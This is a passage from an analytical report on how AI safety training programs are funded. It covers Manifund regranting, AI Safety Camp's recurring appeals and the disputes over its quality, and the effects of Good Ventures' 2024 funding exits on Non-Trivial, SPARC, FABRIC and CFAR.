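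Hardly any of these sums would pay for a whole program. Even the $190,000 for MATS was less than a fifth of the cost of one of its 2022 cohorts. STARA's *Singapore Technical Alignment Research Accelerator* came closest to requesting a full budget, asking for at least $15,304 for a venue, event support, computing and T-shirts. It could ask for so little only because Singapore's AI safety institute already paid one organiser and the other was a volunteer. Small public gifts can cover rooms and food for a group whose salaries come from elsewhere. They can also pay organisers for a few weeks, as they did at WhiteBox.

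Regrantors also gave little to training programs. The five groups at the bottom of the table received a total of $53,000, under 3 percent of the regrants in that cycle. By comparison, one regrantor, Joel Becker, gave $70,000 to two requests for career support and a career change, and Forethought, a research organisation, received $365,000. The main exception among training programs was Apart Research, which received $115,000 from four regrantors during its emergency appeal.

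### Advantages of asking in public

Manifund's clearest advantage is speed. In 2025 it could get money into a grantee's bank account within a week of a regrantor's recommendation, whereas the median LTFF applicant in 2022 and early 2023 waited 29 days just for a decision. The best example from training is from 2023, when MATS participants working with Ethan Perez were short of computing power. Perez contacted Leopold Aschenbrenner, a regrantor, who granted $200,000 a couple of days later and another $200,000 after seeing two months of progress. The $400,000 total was twice what MATS itself raised on the site.

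Getting money quickly mattered less to WhiteBox. It had Araujo's grant by about September 2023 but did not start using it for salaries until December, after LTFF had approved a much larger sum. The early money probably helped most by giving the founders some confidence that the project would happen.

Publishing the reasons for a grant helps people besides the grantee. Araujo explained that WhiteBox's team was junior but promising, and that its main difficulty would be finding experienced mentors. Anyone considering a later grant could read this and check whether WhiteBox had found them. *Why I funded PIBBSS* defends a $25,000 gift to a fellowship that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. It argues that the program supports basic research that might prove critical if AI turns out to be unusually hard to make safe, but admits that much of this research may come to nothing. Rejection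 letters from funds seldom include this much detail, and acceptance letters rarely become public.

Some evidence suggests that other donors notice activity on Manifund. Ryan Kidd of MATS told Manifund that someone had got in touch about funding the program after seeing its request. Manifund also believes that early comments by Kidd and Hubinger helped Timaeus, a research group, raise more from SFF. Richardson (2025) stressed in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that Manifund's regrantors were the first to fund Timaeus, although others later gave it more.

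Manifund also uses Timaeus as its main example in arguing that regranting works. Regrantors gave Timaeus $143,000 in August 2023. It later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treated the original grant like a shareholding and calculated that it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than Manifund's whole regranting budget up to then. This calculation measures later fundraising rather than whether the grant made AI safer, and a single success dominates the result. It is also weak evidence about training programs, which don't usually grow into organisations that attract grants of that size.

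The argument from independence is fairly strong for Open Philanthropy, which had turned down Manifund's own request for money, so regrantors were free to support projects it disliked or had never heard of. When Leech gave to Apart in 2025, he compared it with four other programs for beginners and noted that three of them also had trouble getting money from institutions. But in 2023 nearly all of Manifund's regranting money came from D and SFF, and some of its regrantors had interests of their own. Both regrantors who supported MATS worked at Anthropic, where many MATS graduates go. Manifund remarked that the two were willing to pay for the talent the program brought to their company and field, though the money came from other people.

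### Drawbacks for training programs

Public fundraising takes a lot of work for what it brings in. For its second request, WhiteBox prepared two budgets, a set of forecasts, an account of its first cohort and a list of ways the project might fail. It was also applying to LTFF, another group of donors had rejected it, and a network of smaller donors had not replied. At $2,005, the request may not have covered the hours spent writing it. Newer schemes reduce the repetition somewhat. *Find funding fast* describes a program for small AI safety grants that has three Manifund regrantors as reviewers and lets applicants import an existing Manifund proposal with one click.

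Openness also has drawbacks for applicants. An applicant rejected by LTFF can keep the rejection private, but a failed Manifund request stays online with the amount raised beside the goal. One commenter on the 2023 launch pointed out that this was worse for people with unusual names, whose applications were easy to find by searching. Chen defended the policy as an experiment by one small funder among several, and Manifund advised people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured whether a public failure makes later funders less willing to give.

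A more basic difficulty is that Manifund didn't design regranting to fund established programs. In its 2025 guidance, Manifund asked for grants that were "local, small & fast", and left organisations' yearly budgets to Open Philanthropy and SFF. It said that Hubinger's grant to MATS was less exciting than his grants to the people he mentored there, who had less money and were less well known. Regrantors also tended to prefer projects they had found themselves. They therefore have little reason to cover a training program's salaries for the next year.

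ARENA, a course that teaches the engineering skills needed for AI safety research, doesn't appear among the 146 regrants of Manifund's 2025 cycle. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant to ARENA of £817,200, or about $1 million, which is half of what Manifund's regrantors gave to all projects in that cycle.

Donors may also wait for each other. On AI Safety Camp's page, Chen gave $1,000 but wondered why other donors weren't keener, and another donor pledged $500 partly because the offer would take effect only if others gave about thirty times as much. The minimum means that early donors lose nothing if the request fails, but it doesn't give them a reason to go first, and a page with few pledges can make other donors wary.

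In its 2023 review, Manifund mentioned one possible remedy, the dominant assurance contract, in which donors get their money back plus a small bonus if a request misses its minimum. This gives people a reason to pledge even if they expect the request to fail, and enough such pledges can make it succeed. But somebody has to put up the bonus in advance, which is hard for a program that is short of money.

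## Why did AI Safety Camp keep running out of money?

WhiteBox Research asked for money on Manifund twice, and AI Safety Camp asked three winters in a row, from December 2023 to January 2026, each time to fund the following year's edition. Critics, organisers and former participants of the camp argued publicly about whether it deserved the money, which makes it a good case for examining whether funders reject programs because they are weak.

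### How the camp works

Linda Linsefors initiated the camp and Remmelt Ellen helped launch it. The first edition ran in 2018, and by the end of 2023 the camp had run eight editions with 251 participants in total.

Most mentored programs recruit established researchers and pick juniors to work under them. AI Safety Camp takes open applications for both roles. According to *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual*, anyone with some research experience can propose a project as a research lead, and the organisers help turn it into a workable plan. The lead interviews applicants and chooses a team. The organisers used to handle team applications themselves, but this took more of their time than any other part of the camp, and they often couldn't tell whether someone suited a specialised project. Under the timetable in *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, leads apply in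 September, team members in November, and the teams work from mid-January to mid-April.

Linsefors accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a coherent account of how it might reduce AI risk, and no large risk of doing harm. Projects didn't compete for places. This policy makes the camp cheap to expand because it doesn't need scarce, well-known mentors, but participants depend heavily on a lead who may never have led research before. Much of the criticism of the camp stems from this policy.

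### Four editions

The 9th edition ran from January to April 2024, when the camp had no money it could safely spend on salaries. In June 2023 the organisers had frozen a year's pay for three people, and their operations coordinator had to leave. That left only Linsefors and Ellen, the camp's smallest staff ever, to run the edition. It began with 130 participants on 26 projects, and the organisers' final count was 159, the most the camp had ever had.

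In December 2023, the organisers posted an appeal on Manifund that offered donors a stripped-down 10th edition for $58,000 as an alternative to the normal one at $313,000. The cheaper edition would pay two organisers $7,000 a month for four months, with no stipends for participants and no continuing support for teams once their projects had begun. The appeal's minimum was $28,000. By late January, five donors had offered a total of $7,000 on Manifund and another had given €5,000 directly. Remmelt Ellen and Linsefors then warned that their personal savings were running out and that there would be no 10th edition without funding (Remmelt and Linsefors, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, 2024).

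The warning worked. Manifund extended the deadline by two weeks, and the camp's first withdrawal was $48,257. Donations to the 10th edition eventually reached $68,463 in 35 gifts, according to the transactions on Ellen's Manifund page. Two gifts of $15,000 each made up 44 percent of the total.

The 10th edition cost $189,000, including $110,000 for three organisers' salaries and $76,000 for stipends. Known donations cover little more than half of that. They were the Manifund money, $7,500 from other private donors, and $30,000 from SFF's speculation grantors, who can make quick grants outside its main round. The remaining $83,000 or so has no known source. In mid-2024 Ellen reported that the organisers had found money for their back pay and for the next edition's salaries, but he didn't say where it came from. Some of the frozen FTX money may have become safe to use by then, though this is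 a guess.

On 21 January 2025, the appeal for the 11th edition had $6,000 and eleven days left to reach its $15,000 minimum. It passed the minimum and ended with $45,185, slightly more than the total reported earlier because one more small gift arrived. SFF then gave the camp $90,000 in its 2025 round and pledged up to $110,000 more to match other donations, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp*. The 11th edition opened to team members that November, as the organisers announced in *AI Safety Camp 11*, and ran in early 2026.

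Three donors soon gave $20,000 towards the match. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen asked for the other $90,000 and set a minimum of $20,000. The appeal had raised nothing by 24 January 2026. A single gift of $40,000 then took it past the minimum, and four small gifts brought the total to $40,290. With matching, this would be about $80,000, nearly two-thirds of the $126,000 the organisers wanted for a basic edition. About $50,000 of SFF's pledge probably went unused when the offer expired at the end of March.

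| Edition | Dates | Minimum; full budget or goal | Raised on Manifund | Other known money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9th | January to April 2024 | — | — | $99,000 from SFF, for stipends only |
| 10th | January to April 2025 | $28,000; $313,000 | $68,463 | $30,000 from SFF, $7,500 from private donors |
| 11th | January to April 2026 | $15,000; $300,000 | $45,185 | $90,000 from SFF, plus $20,000 in donations and an equal match |
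| 12th | Early 2027, on the usual timetable | $20,000; $90,000 | $40,290 | About $40,000 in matching from SFF |

In November 2026, Ellen's Manifund account held $13,021 and had no appeal for a 13th edition. All three earlier appeals appeared around December or January, so the lack of one in November did not yet show whether the camp's funding was secure.

### What each sum would buy

Ellen set out four levels of funding for the 11th edition. The lower ones counted on $21,000 left over from earlier camps.

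| Raised | What the camp would run | What the money would mainly pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 10 projects, but no full edition | A basic income of $18,000 for each of two organisers |
| $40,000 | A full edition with 25 projects | $30,500 for each of two organisers |
| $70,000 | 35 projects | A third organiser |
| $300,000 | 40 projects | Stipends |

Early funding adds the most projects per dollar. Increasing funding from $15,000 to $40,000 adds fifteen projects at about $1,700 each, and the next $30,000 adds ten more at $3,000 each. The last $230,000 adds only five, or $46,000 for each extra project, because nearly all of it goes to participants on projects that would have run anyway.

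Linsefors calculated that stipends made up 76 percent of the full budget. In a comment on Remmelt's *We don't want to post again "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"* (2025), she more or less agreed with a reader who asked whether they brought less than a fifth of the benefit. She called stipends the least cost-effective part of the camp and ranked them as its lowest priority, except for people in low-income countries. The organisers still wanted to offer stipends if somebody would fund them, because they help participants commit to a project and avoid taking side jobs. Chris Leong, who had led a project, said that his stipend let him worry less about money and concentrate on the work. Another former participant, who had received about $900, thought the camp should have saved the money to keep itself running longer. He pointed out that SPAR, a similar part-time program, attracted people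 without paying them.

One commenter suspected that the $300,000 goal discouraged donors, who might overlook the $15,000 minimum and think a small gift would make no difference. That seems plausible. Stipends were only 40 percent of what the camp spent on its 10th edition, and the lack of a modest income for two or three organisers threatened its survival each winter.

### The "last camp" appeal

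The same commenter warned that the organisers could announce a possible last camp only so many times, and that donors who had already saved it once would want a plan to make it more financially viable. Linsefors replied that most of the suggested changes were speculative, and that the camp had survived every year since 2017 by running the program its organisers thought best. Her reply is in tension with the organisers' warnings of a last camp, because if the camp always survives, a donor can reasonably leave the next rescue to somebody else.

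The number of gifts on Manifund fell from 35 for the 10th edition to 25 for the 11th and five for the 12th. The largest gift made up 22 percent of the first total, 44 percent of the second and 99 percent of the third. Small donors seem to have tired of the appeals, but the third one also offered matching instead of warning of closure, and donors could give through another website. It may have raised less from the public just because it sounded less urgent.

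Urgent appeals have other drawbacks. Ellen argued that a steadier income would let organisers plan ahead and commit fully. He thought the camp's two weakest editions were the 3rd, when he was burned out, and the 4th, which moved online at short notice because of Covid. Both had very little money. The camp then received $85,000 from LTFF and $35,000 from another funder in 2021.

### The critics and their answers

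Habryka gave the most detailed reasons for turning the camp down. He assessed the research leads and their teams directly for LTFF, apparently before the 2023 edition. Almost none of them excited him, and he thought the leads were markedly worse than in earlier years. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few, so he recommended against a grant. He still approved of LTFF's grants to earlier camps, but he didn't want to assume that later editions would work as well, because the new format depended more on its leads.

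Linsefors replied that this was one person's opinion, and that a camp that accepts many kinds of project will always host some that a given expert dislikes. She expected experts to disagree about which ones. She also noted that Habryka had turned against the camp just as AI safety funding fell. Her reply explains why he might dislike many of the projects, but it doesn't show that the leads were as good as before. Leong was grateful to the camp but also wanted it to filter projects more.

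The camp has since become more selective, at least about research proposals. Before the 9th edition, it rejected a fifth of them. For the 11th, Robert Kralisch, who had taken over the research side from Linsefors, accepted 19 of 31, according to the camp's donation page.

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, also objected in the comments on Remmelt and Linsefors's January 2024 post that all but two of the papers the camp listed dated from 2021 or earlier, and that neither of the two had appeared at a top conference. Lucius Bushnaq, a former participant who worked at Apollo Research, answered that the list had only eight papers, about one and a half a year up to 2021 and one a year afterwards, which was too few to show a decline. Linsefors added that most of the camp's value came from training, so its alumni's later work mattered more than what they wrote in three months of part-time work.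 Kwa accepted the point enough to add a link to her reply.

He also read one of the camp's research posts that he felt able to judge. He thought it was slightly worse than a post of his own that took nine weeks of work, which he didn't consider good enough to publish. He estimated that the team had spent 24 person-weeks on theirs, but a team member put it at 12 to 15 and said the team were beginners who had spent much of that time learning. This was only one post, but few people in the dispute seem to have looked this closely at the camp's research.

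### Competition from MATS

Kwa thought that MATS had become more prestigious and would take the best applicants, leaving the camp with weaker ones. Linsefors agreed that the camp's applicants would be weaker on average but rejected the conclusion. She argued that anyone who thinks only programs like MATS are worth running must believe that only the very best people matter and that those programs never turn any of them away. She thought the first claim was probably wrong and the second absurd. Some of the camp's participants had gone on to MATS, which suggests that the camp finds people a more selective program would not yet recognise. It also suits people who can't leave a job or a degree for several months.

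Marius Hobbhahn, who attended the camp in 2021–22 and later led Apollo Research, thought MATS had helped him more. But he estimated that the camp was about 50 times cheaper, apparently per participant. Linsefors estimated that the camp cost $600 to $3,000 a person and guessed that MATS cost about $50,000, which would make the camp 17 to 83 times cheaper. The camp therefore doesn't have to match MATS to be worth funding, though the comparison depends on how much more a donor values the strongest researchers.

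### Ellen's views and the shared budget

The most personal objection was to Ellen, who runs the camp's projects to stop or restrict AI development. He believes that nobody can control artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks), and in 2023 he repeatedly shared technical writing by Forrest Landry that argued for this. Kwa was 90 percent sure that Landry's writing was "obvious crankery" and worried that Ellen couldn't tell such work from good research.

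Ellen conceded that he shouldn't have shared some of the posts, because they were unpolished and explained the argument badly. He defended the argument itself, saying that SFF had given $170,000 for work on it and that the researcher Anders Sandberg had spent six hours discussing it. Linsefors answered that she disagreed with Ellen about whether AI could be made safe, but that most of the projects were hers and he had never accepted one she would have rejected. Bushnaq remembered Ellen posting similar material during Bushnaq's own edition of the camp, but had still found that edition fantastic.

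This became Habryka's main objection. In early 2025 he wrote that campaigning to stop AI was reasonable, but that he had lost confidence in Ellen's thinking and might otherwise have filled the funding gap himself. He had also heard several people hesitate to join the camp because of Ellen. Ellen complained that Habryka had judged him without giving specifics, and Habryka replied that people had already spent many hours explaining their objections to Ellen. It had been reassuring that Linsefors ran most of the projects, but she was about to leave because she had grown tired of organising the same event. She said she still thought the camp was great.

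Some donors might have paid for research but not for political campaigns, or the other way round. The former participant who had questioned stipends urged the camp to raise money for each separately. Ellen resisted because he feared that the organisers would split into factions and end up with unequal pay, and because they spent at least half their time on work that served every project. The camp had offered to earmark gifts in December 2023, and in 2025 it made this a formal option for donations of $5,000 or more.

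Of the first $20,000 the camp received under this arrangement, $15,000 was for projects to stop or pause AI. Three gifts don't prove much, but they don't support the idea that separate budgets would bring in a lot more money for research. The stop and pause projects also became a larger part of the camp, which gave donors who objected to them more reason to hesitate. The 9th edition offered four such projects out of 29, while for the 11th Ellen was preparing ten alongside Kralisch's 19.

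### Arb Research's estimate

The organisers often cited an estimate that the camp produced a new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 it spent. The estimate came from *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024), which the organisers had commissioned from Arb, a research consultancy. Holton published it on 23 January 2024, and the organisers used the figure the next day in a warning that the camp might be over.

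The researchers studied the 101 participants in editions 4 to 6, which were held online and long enough ago for careers to have developed. They found 21 people who had no publications before the camp and at least one on AI afterwards, not counting the camp project or anything that grew from it. Eight of them, or 7.9 percent of the 101 participants, had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field and had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

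In a less conclusive survey, four of the 24 former participants who replied said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. That is 17 percent of those who replied, or 1.6 percent of all 249 participants if the camp was pivotal for nobody else. Holton and Yagudin estimated the share at 5 to 10 percent, with 70 percent confidence. They assumed 100 participants a year and took a yearly cost of $60,000 to $300,000 from the organisers' proposals.

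| Yearly cost | 5 percent become researchers | 10 percent become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 each | $6,000 each |
| $300,000 | $60,000 each | $30,000 each |

The full range is therefore $6,000 to $60,000. The familiar $12,000 to $30,000 comes from pairing the low budget with the low success rate and the high budget with the high one. That pairing would make sense if a better-funded camp produced more researchers, but the study didn't test this. Applied to the 10th edition's actual cost of $189,000, the same method gives about $19,000 to $38,000. With the lowest survey rate, the range would be roughly $37,000 to $187,000. The percentage is also based on only eight people, so chance alone could put the true rate anywhere between about 4 and 15 percent.

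Kwa objected that the camp had paid for the assessment. Arb also had close links to the camp. Holton and Yagudin disclosed that Arb's two directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were alumni, and that the camp's organisers could comment on the report before publication. Holton had no connection to the camp, but the report gave Leech as its example of a typical researcher the camp had produced. It also named Bushnaq, a donor who would soon defend the camp, as the most impactful of those who called it pivotal. Ellen agreed that readers should treat the findings with some scepticism. Linsefors said the organisers had wanted to test their own beliefs and would not have wanted Arb to hide bad news.

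Other critics questioned what the figure measured. A few people do most of the important research in a field, so Kwa would rather have known the value of the alumni's research than how many of them became researchers. One reader thought the camps differed too much to assess together, but Leech replied that the main estimate used only online editions. MATS replied that it mostly aimed to speed up people already on their way into the field, so the two programs should not be compared by the cost of a new researcher.

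Holton's estimate, which he revised in the comments, depended heavily on his assumptions. He first assumed that each new researcher would do ten years of useful work, which gave 333 years of research per million dollars. A reader pointed out that the model he was using for comparison discounted future work by 20 percent a year. Holton then applied that discount, counted only half of the new researchers as scientists, and got about 75 years. He added that a three-year delay before they entered the field would halve that figure.

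The estimate is still useful. Holton had expected to find hardly anyone whose career the camp had changed, but he found several clear examples. LTFF's grants for people learning to do AI safety research came to about $53,000 for a year's work, so the camp looks reasonably cheap by comparison across most of the estimate's range. But the evidence comes from editions before the changes that Habryka disliked, so it can't show whether his complaint was right.

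### Is refusal a sign of low quality?

Kwa began by estimating a more than 30 percent chance that the funders had a good reason for refusing. Bushnaq gave their refusals hardly any weight because he thought so little of their competence.

A refusal should count for less against a program when the funder is short of money or is copying another funder's decision. As an invented example, suppose that half of 100 applicants are strong, and that a funder accepts 60 percent of the strong ones and 20 percent of the weak ones. It would accept 40 percent overall, close to LTFF's rate before its shortage. It would refuse 20 strong applicants and 40 weak ones, so a refused program would still have a one-in-three chance of being strong. If a second funder with the same standards judged the program independently and also refused it, the chance would fall to one in five. If the second funder copied the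 first, the chance would stay at one in three. If the first funder ran short of money and accepted only half as many of each kind, a program it refused would have a 44 percent chance of being strong.

LTFF and SFF both refused to fund the camp, largely on one person's judgement. According to the organisers' December 2023 appeal, the same person had assessed the camp for both funders. He had been too busy to look closely that time, and replied with a guess that most of the projects would not interest him. He was evidently Habryka, since Ellen later recalled the same exchange with him.

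Open Philanthropy made its own decision and hasn't explained its reasons in detail. The head of the team that had assessed the camp said that the organisers' involvement in protests had played no part. This was a reply to the former participant from the stipend debate, who had suggested that Ellen's public stances would make funding the camp politically impossible for Open Philanthropy. Ellen thought that the camp didn't fit Open Philanthropy's grant programs, which favoured university courses and highly selective schemes. He also admitted that his public criticism of its support for AI companies can't have helped, and that he and Linsefors had spent little time getting to know funders.

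Some evidence suggests that donors copied each other. The former participant had met dozens of people at conferences who admired the camp, didn't know why it lacked funding, and thought slightly less of it as a result. Austin Chen, one of the camp's donors, said he had no independent view of its quality and relied mostly on what he had read. A commenter who had decided against the camp agreed that success or failure in raising money was only weak evidence of quality, because there were so few funders.

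Praise for the camp also spreads second-hand. In all its recent appeals, the camp quoted the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who ranked it first among programs for bringing people into the field. But his recommendation began with "By all accounts" and reported that everyone said the camp was great. On Manifund's copy of the 10th edition's page, an early donor gave a seed grant while stating that he had done no in-depth evaluation. Much of the camp's reputation, good and bad, therefore seems to rest on a few first-hand judgements.

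Later funding decisions provide a slightly better test. By January 2025, projects that had started at the camp had received about $1.4 million in grants. The largest share, $594,000, went to a policy project from the 8th edition, which Habryka had apparently declined to fund. Open Philanthropy, which would not fund the camp, provided $200,000 of that. The camp's open selection could therefore find at least one project that a major funder wanted to support. This is little evidence about the average project, and Habryka had said that he liked a few of them. The $1.4 million total also somewhat overstates the camp's record, since about $305,000 of it appears to have gone to a project that Ellen led himself.

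In 2024, SFF gave the camp no main grant. It explained that it had around 100 projects to consider and that money was tight, and one person there said they were a big believer in the camp. A year later SFF committed up to $200,000, although the camp had the same basic format and had just lost its most trusted organiser. This change is harder to explain if the earlier refusals reflected a settled view that the camp was weak. The more likely explanation is that SFF had more room in its budget or different people making the choice.

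The refusals are fairly weak evidence against the camp. Habryka's direct assessment of the leads deserves more weight, but so does the experience of alumni such as Bushnaq, who thought he might never have entered the field without the camp. Neither covers the editions since Linsefors left. Holton wanted to repeat the analysis on the 8th edition, which had many participants and a single format. Linsefors said in early 2024 that a second Arb report would include interviews with the camp's most successful alumni.

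## What did Good Ventures stop funding in 2024, and which entry programs lost money?

Open Philanthropy turned down AI Safety Camp but supported several other training programs for years, until its main donor, Good Ventures, announced in June 2024 that it would stop funding a number of small areas. Among training programs, this mainly affected those for high-school students and those that taught rationality, which in this community means methods for reasoning and making decisions well. The best-documented of the affected programs were all still running in 2026, mostly with money from other sources.

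### The June 2024 announcement

Good Ventures wrote that it would exit "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It was not leaving any whole program, and it generally planned to keep increasing its giving in existing areas through Open Philanthropy. By default, it would not expand into new causes in the near term.

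Good Ventures was giving roughly $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, so 5 percent would be about $30 million. The 10 percent limit also did little to protect a small field. Camps for teenagers belonged to a focus area called Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, which helps people start working on AI, pandemics and other large-scale dangers. Good Ventures could stop funding all of these camps and stay within both limits.

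Good Ventures said it had added many causes over the previous couple of years, and that they took up too much of its leaders' time and energy. It stressed that the decision was its own, not Open Philanthropy's staff's, and did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It thought it was very likely giving up significant opportunities, and hoped other donors would fund some of them.

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, apologised to the affected grantees and warned that Open Philanthropy would now apply a higher bar to any grant that might draw on Good Ventures' limited attention. Its staff would be less free to recommend projects even in areas that Good Ventures had not left. Berger expected other donors to find better opportunities as a result. The 5 percent figure covers only the formal exits, and nobody seems to have estimated how many other grants the higher bar ruled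 out.

Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it was leaving. Several readers asked for one so that other donors would know where to give, and commenters compiled a partial list that included wild animal welfare, farmed shrimp and other invertebrates, and research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Moskovitz declined to explain individual decisions because he thought more detail would only give people more to attack.

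The most useful list for AI safety came from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who had helped SFF choose its grants in 2024. He described four categories that Good Ventures had stopped funding and made clear that they were his own:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks
- "post-alignment" causes, such as digital sentience and the regulation of explosive economic growth
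- the rationality community, including the training organisations SPARC and CFAR
- high-school outreach, such as Non-Trivial

The last two overlap, since SPARC teaches rationality to high-school students.

### Todd's estimates

Todd guessed that many of the groups Good Ventures wasn't funding could reach only about 25 percent of the philanthropic money for AI safety. He didn't explain this estimate, but his other figures suggest a plausible range of 20 to 50 percent. He wrote that Good Ventures provided more than half of that money, leaving less than half from other donors, and that organisations it supported often got 80 percent of their funding from it, leaving 20 percent from other sources.

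He also estimated that these groups faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high in SFF's 2024 round. If a donor with the ordinary bar would pay up to $3,000 for one more student who goes on to work in AI safety, a program that Good Ventures had excluded would have to achieve the same result for $1,000 to $2,000. Programs between the two bars were good enough in principle for the field's largest donor, but had no funder. SFF had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in that round and gave more than $19 million, which Todd said was still not enough to fill all the gaps.

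Todd had seen the applications, so his estimates deserve some weight, but they don't isolate the effect of the exits. He applied them to a wider set of organisations, including think tanks outside the United States, political campaigns that foundations can't legally support, and groups that Open Philanthropy had judged not good enough. He gave no separate figure for training programs. He also expected new donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years.

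### Non-Trivial

Non-Trivial runs an online fellowship in which teenagers research a problem of their choice, with mentors and scholarships. It covers many global problems besides AI, so it's a less direct route into AI safety than a camp or MATS. It had already lost the support of the FTX Future Fund, which the EA Forum's *Non-Trivial* page lists as an early supporter along with Open Philanthropy.

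In December 2024, Non-Trivial appealed for money to fill what it called an unexpected gap after Good Ventures stopped funding high-school programs. It already had enough money for most of 2025. It wanted about $360,000 by 1 March to take 100 more fellows that year and match its 2024 size, or about $3,600 for each extra place. Its preferred plan had 150 fellows and its smallest had 50. It also wanted about $1 million for its core operations in 2026, and said it needed to know early to keep its team.

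Non-Trivial was raising money a year ahead, but Todd's post mentioned only the $1 million, so a reader could have thought that Non-Trivial was about to close.

In its appeal, Non-Trivial quoted the program's lead grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, who wanted someone to fund it and said Open Philanthropy estimated that it met the cost-effectiveness bar "for this kind of outreach work". Non-Trivial had an obvious reason to print this, but grantmakers rarely vouch in public for a program that their own organisation has stopped supporting, and the quotation is consistent with Good Ventures' statement that the exits were not a judgement of quality. The estimates must have been uncertain. Participants were 14 to 20 years old and the first fellowship had taken place only two years earlier, so Non-Trivial had to rely on signs such as test scores, university places and exit surveys.

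Non-Trivial kept running through 2025 and began to work more closely with Leaf, which offers online courses to a similar group of teenagers. Leaf was short of money too. It depended on the EA Infrastructure Fund, and its appeal for 2025 asked for £70,000 ($90,000) and described its future as uncertain. It had contacted several funders and received one rejection and no new commitments. Leaf didn't blame Good Ventures. School outreach seems to have been hard to fund anyway, although Good Ventures' exit also removed the donor Leaf might have approached next.

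By the end of 2025, Leaf and Non-Trivial were recruiting students together and considering formally merging their programs. In 2026, they reported that Non-Trivial had moved under Leaf's charity, though each kept its own programs. Carina Initiatives, a philanthropic funder, had agreed to be their main supporter for several years. Jonah Boucher of Leaf helped lead the combined organisation full-time, and Non-Trivial's founder, Peter McIntyre, became an adviser.

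Almost as many Non-Trivial fellows finished their projects in 2026 (125) as in 2024 (132). The fellowship and a larger introductory program together cost about $300,000, less than a third of the $1 million Non-Trivial had sought for that year's core operations. The lower figure might leave out shared staff and other overheads, which could explain part of the difference. Still, the program evidently ran without the full amount.

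Leaf also began asking parents to pay what they can, a source of income that hardly any AI safety program has. About 40 percent of the students on one course asked for and received free places. Two courses in 2026 raised $104,000 this way, which left about $29,000 after their direct costs. This probably works because parents already pay for activities that might help a child get into a good university. Programs for working adults would find it harder to raise money from parents.

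### SPARC and the European camps

SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, is a free camp for about 30 students strong in mathematics and science. Good Ventures' *SPARC — General Support* lists a $180,000 "exit grant" in August 2024, a last payment to help an organisation adjust. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists $700,000 for SPARC in 2022, given through CFAR.

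The $180,000 exit grant was generous for a camp of this size. SPARC put its costs at $100,000 to $150,000 a year in a Manifund request for 2026, so the grant would pay for one summer and part or most of another. SPARC had also found $120,000 from "quant sponsors", presumably quantitative trading firms, which would cover most or possibly all of a year's costs. The camp had run every year since 2012, and its organisers expected that if it ever stopped, it would be because the instructors had moved on to other projects.

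SPARC's organisers did not want to depend only on these sponsors, and asked for extra money for student projects. They gave no reason, but they were probably worried about the sponsors' priorities. Trading firms and AI safety organisations both hire people who are good at mathematics, so a firm hoping to recruit from the camp might not mind if the AI safety classes disappeared. There is no sign that the classes have disappeared. SPARC's AI safety teachers have worked at MATS and BlueDot, and some students in its latest group were interested in mechanistic interpretability.

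FABRIC, a Prague nonprofit, runs similar camps in Europe. The best known is the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), which began in 2016 as an offshoot of SPARC. These camps had received far more funding than SPARC. Open Philanthropy had recommended $4,715,000 for ESPR, partly to fund a London residency for former students. Its *FABRIC General Support* grant adds $1,436,000 over two years, or $718,000 a year.

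Open Philanthropy expected FABRIC's $582,000 exit grant to last about a year (*FABRIC General Support 2024*). The exit grant followed one from February 2024, which was probably the two-year grant. If so, FABRIC had enough money for about three years from early 2024, and far more time to adapt than most programs in this field get when a funder leaves. ESPR now says that funding from Carina Initiatives keeps its camps free. FABRIC scheduled two camps in Somerset, England, for summer 2026: ESPR and a program on AI and reasoning in its third year.

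Good Ventures gave reasonable notice in the cases on record, though one reader of the June announcement had worried that it might withdraw too fast. The reader compared this to a mass layoff, where employers owe more notice because many people will be looking for the same jobs at once. SPARC, FABRIC and Non-Trivial each had money for roughly another year or more, and each used that time to find other funding. But Carina Initiatives now supports both FABRIC and Non-Trivial, so these two programs have mostly replaced one large donor with another.

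### CFAR

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is on Todd's list, but it had little funding to lose in 2024. Open Philanthropy's grants page lists general support of $1 million in 2018 and $375,000 in 2020, and afterwards only money for SPARC. The exit ruled out a possible future grant but didn't end a current one.

CFAR runs four-and-a-half-day residential workshops. From 2012 to 2020 they were an important way into AI safety, and most of CFAR's donations came from people worried about AI, many of whom valued CFAR for recruiting researchers. In its year-end appeal for 2025, CFAR counted about 1,900 people who had attended a program at least that long. Co-founder Anna Salamon became uneasy about this work around 2020. She felt staff had judged guests too narrowly by how useful they might be and had encouraged them to defer to CFAR's authority.

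Salamon restarted the workshops in 2025, but CFAR no longer aims to recruit people into AI safety or tells donors that it will reduce the risk from AI. She acknowledged that this removed the main reasons people had donated, and that CFAR had not yet shown it could support itself. If the new approach did not bring in enough money, she planned to close CFAR rather than return to the old one.

CFAR reported on Manifund that it received $150,000 from SFF and $166,000 from a private donor in 2025. Its public appeal then fell short of its goal, but it still planned workshops for January and September 2026. Unlike most training programs, it could also fall back on a venue it owned in Bodega Bay, California, and Salamon thought that selling it would pay for a few years of work. CFAR's difficulties therefore come mostly from its own change of direction, and it no longer really counts as an AI safety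 entry program.

| Organisation | Last known grant through Open Philanthropy | Later funding | Activity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Trivial | Amount unknown; funded through most of 2025 | Carina Initiatives | 125 fellows finished |
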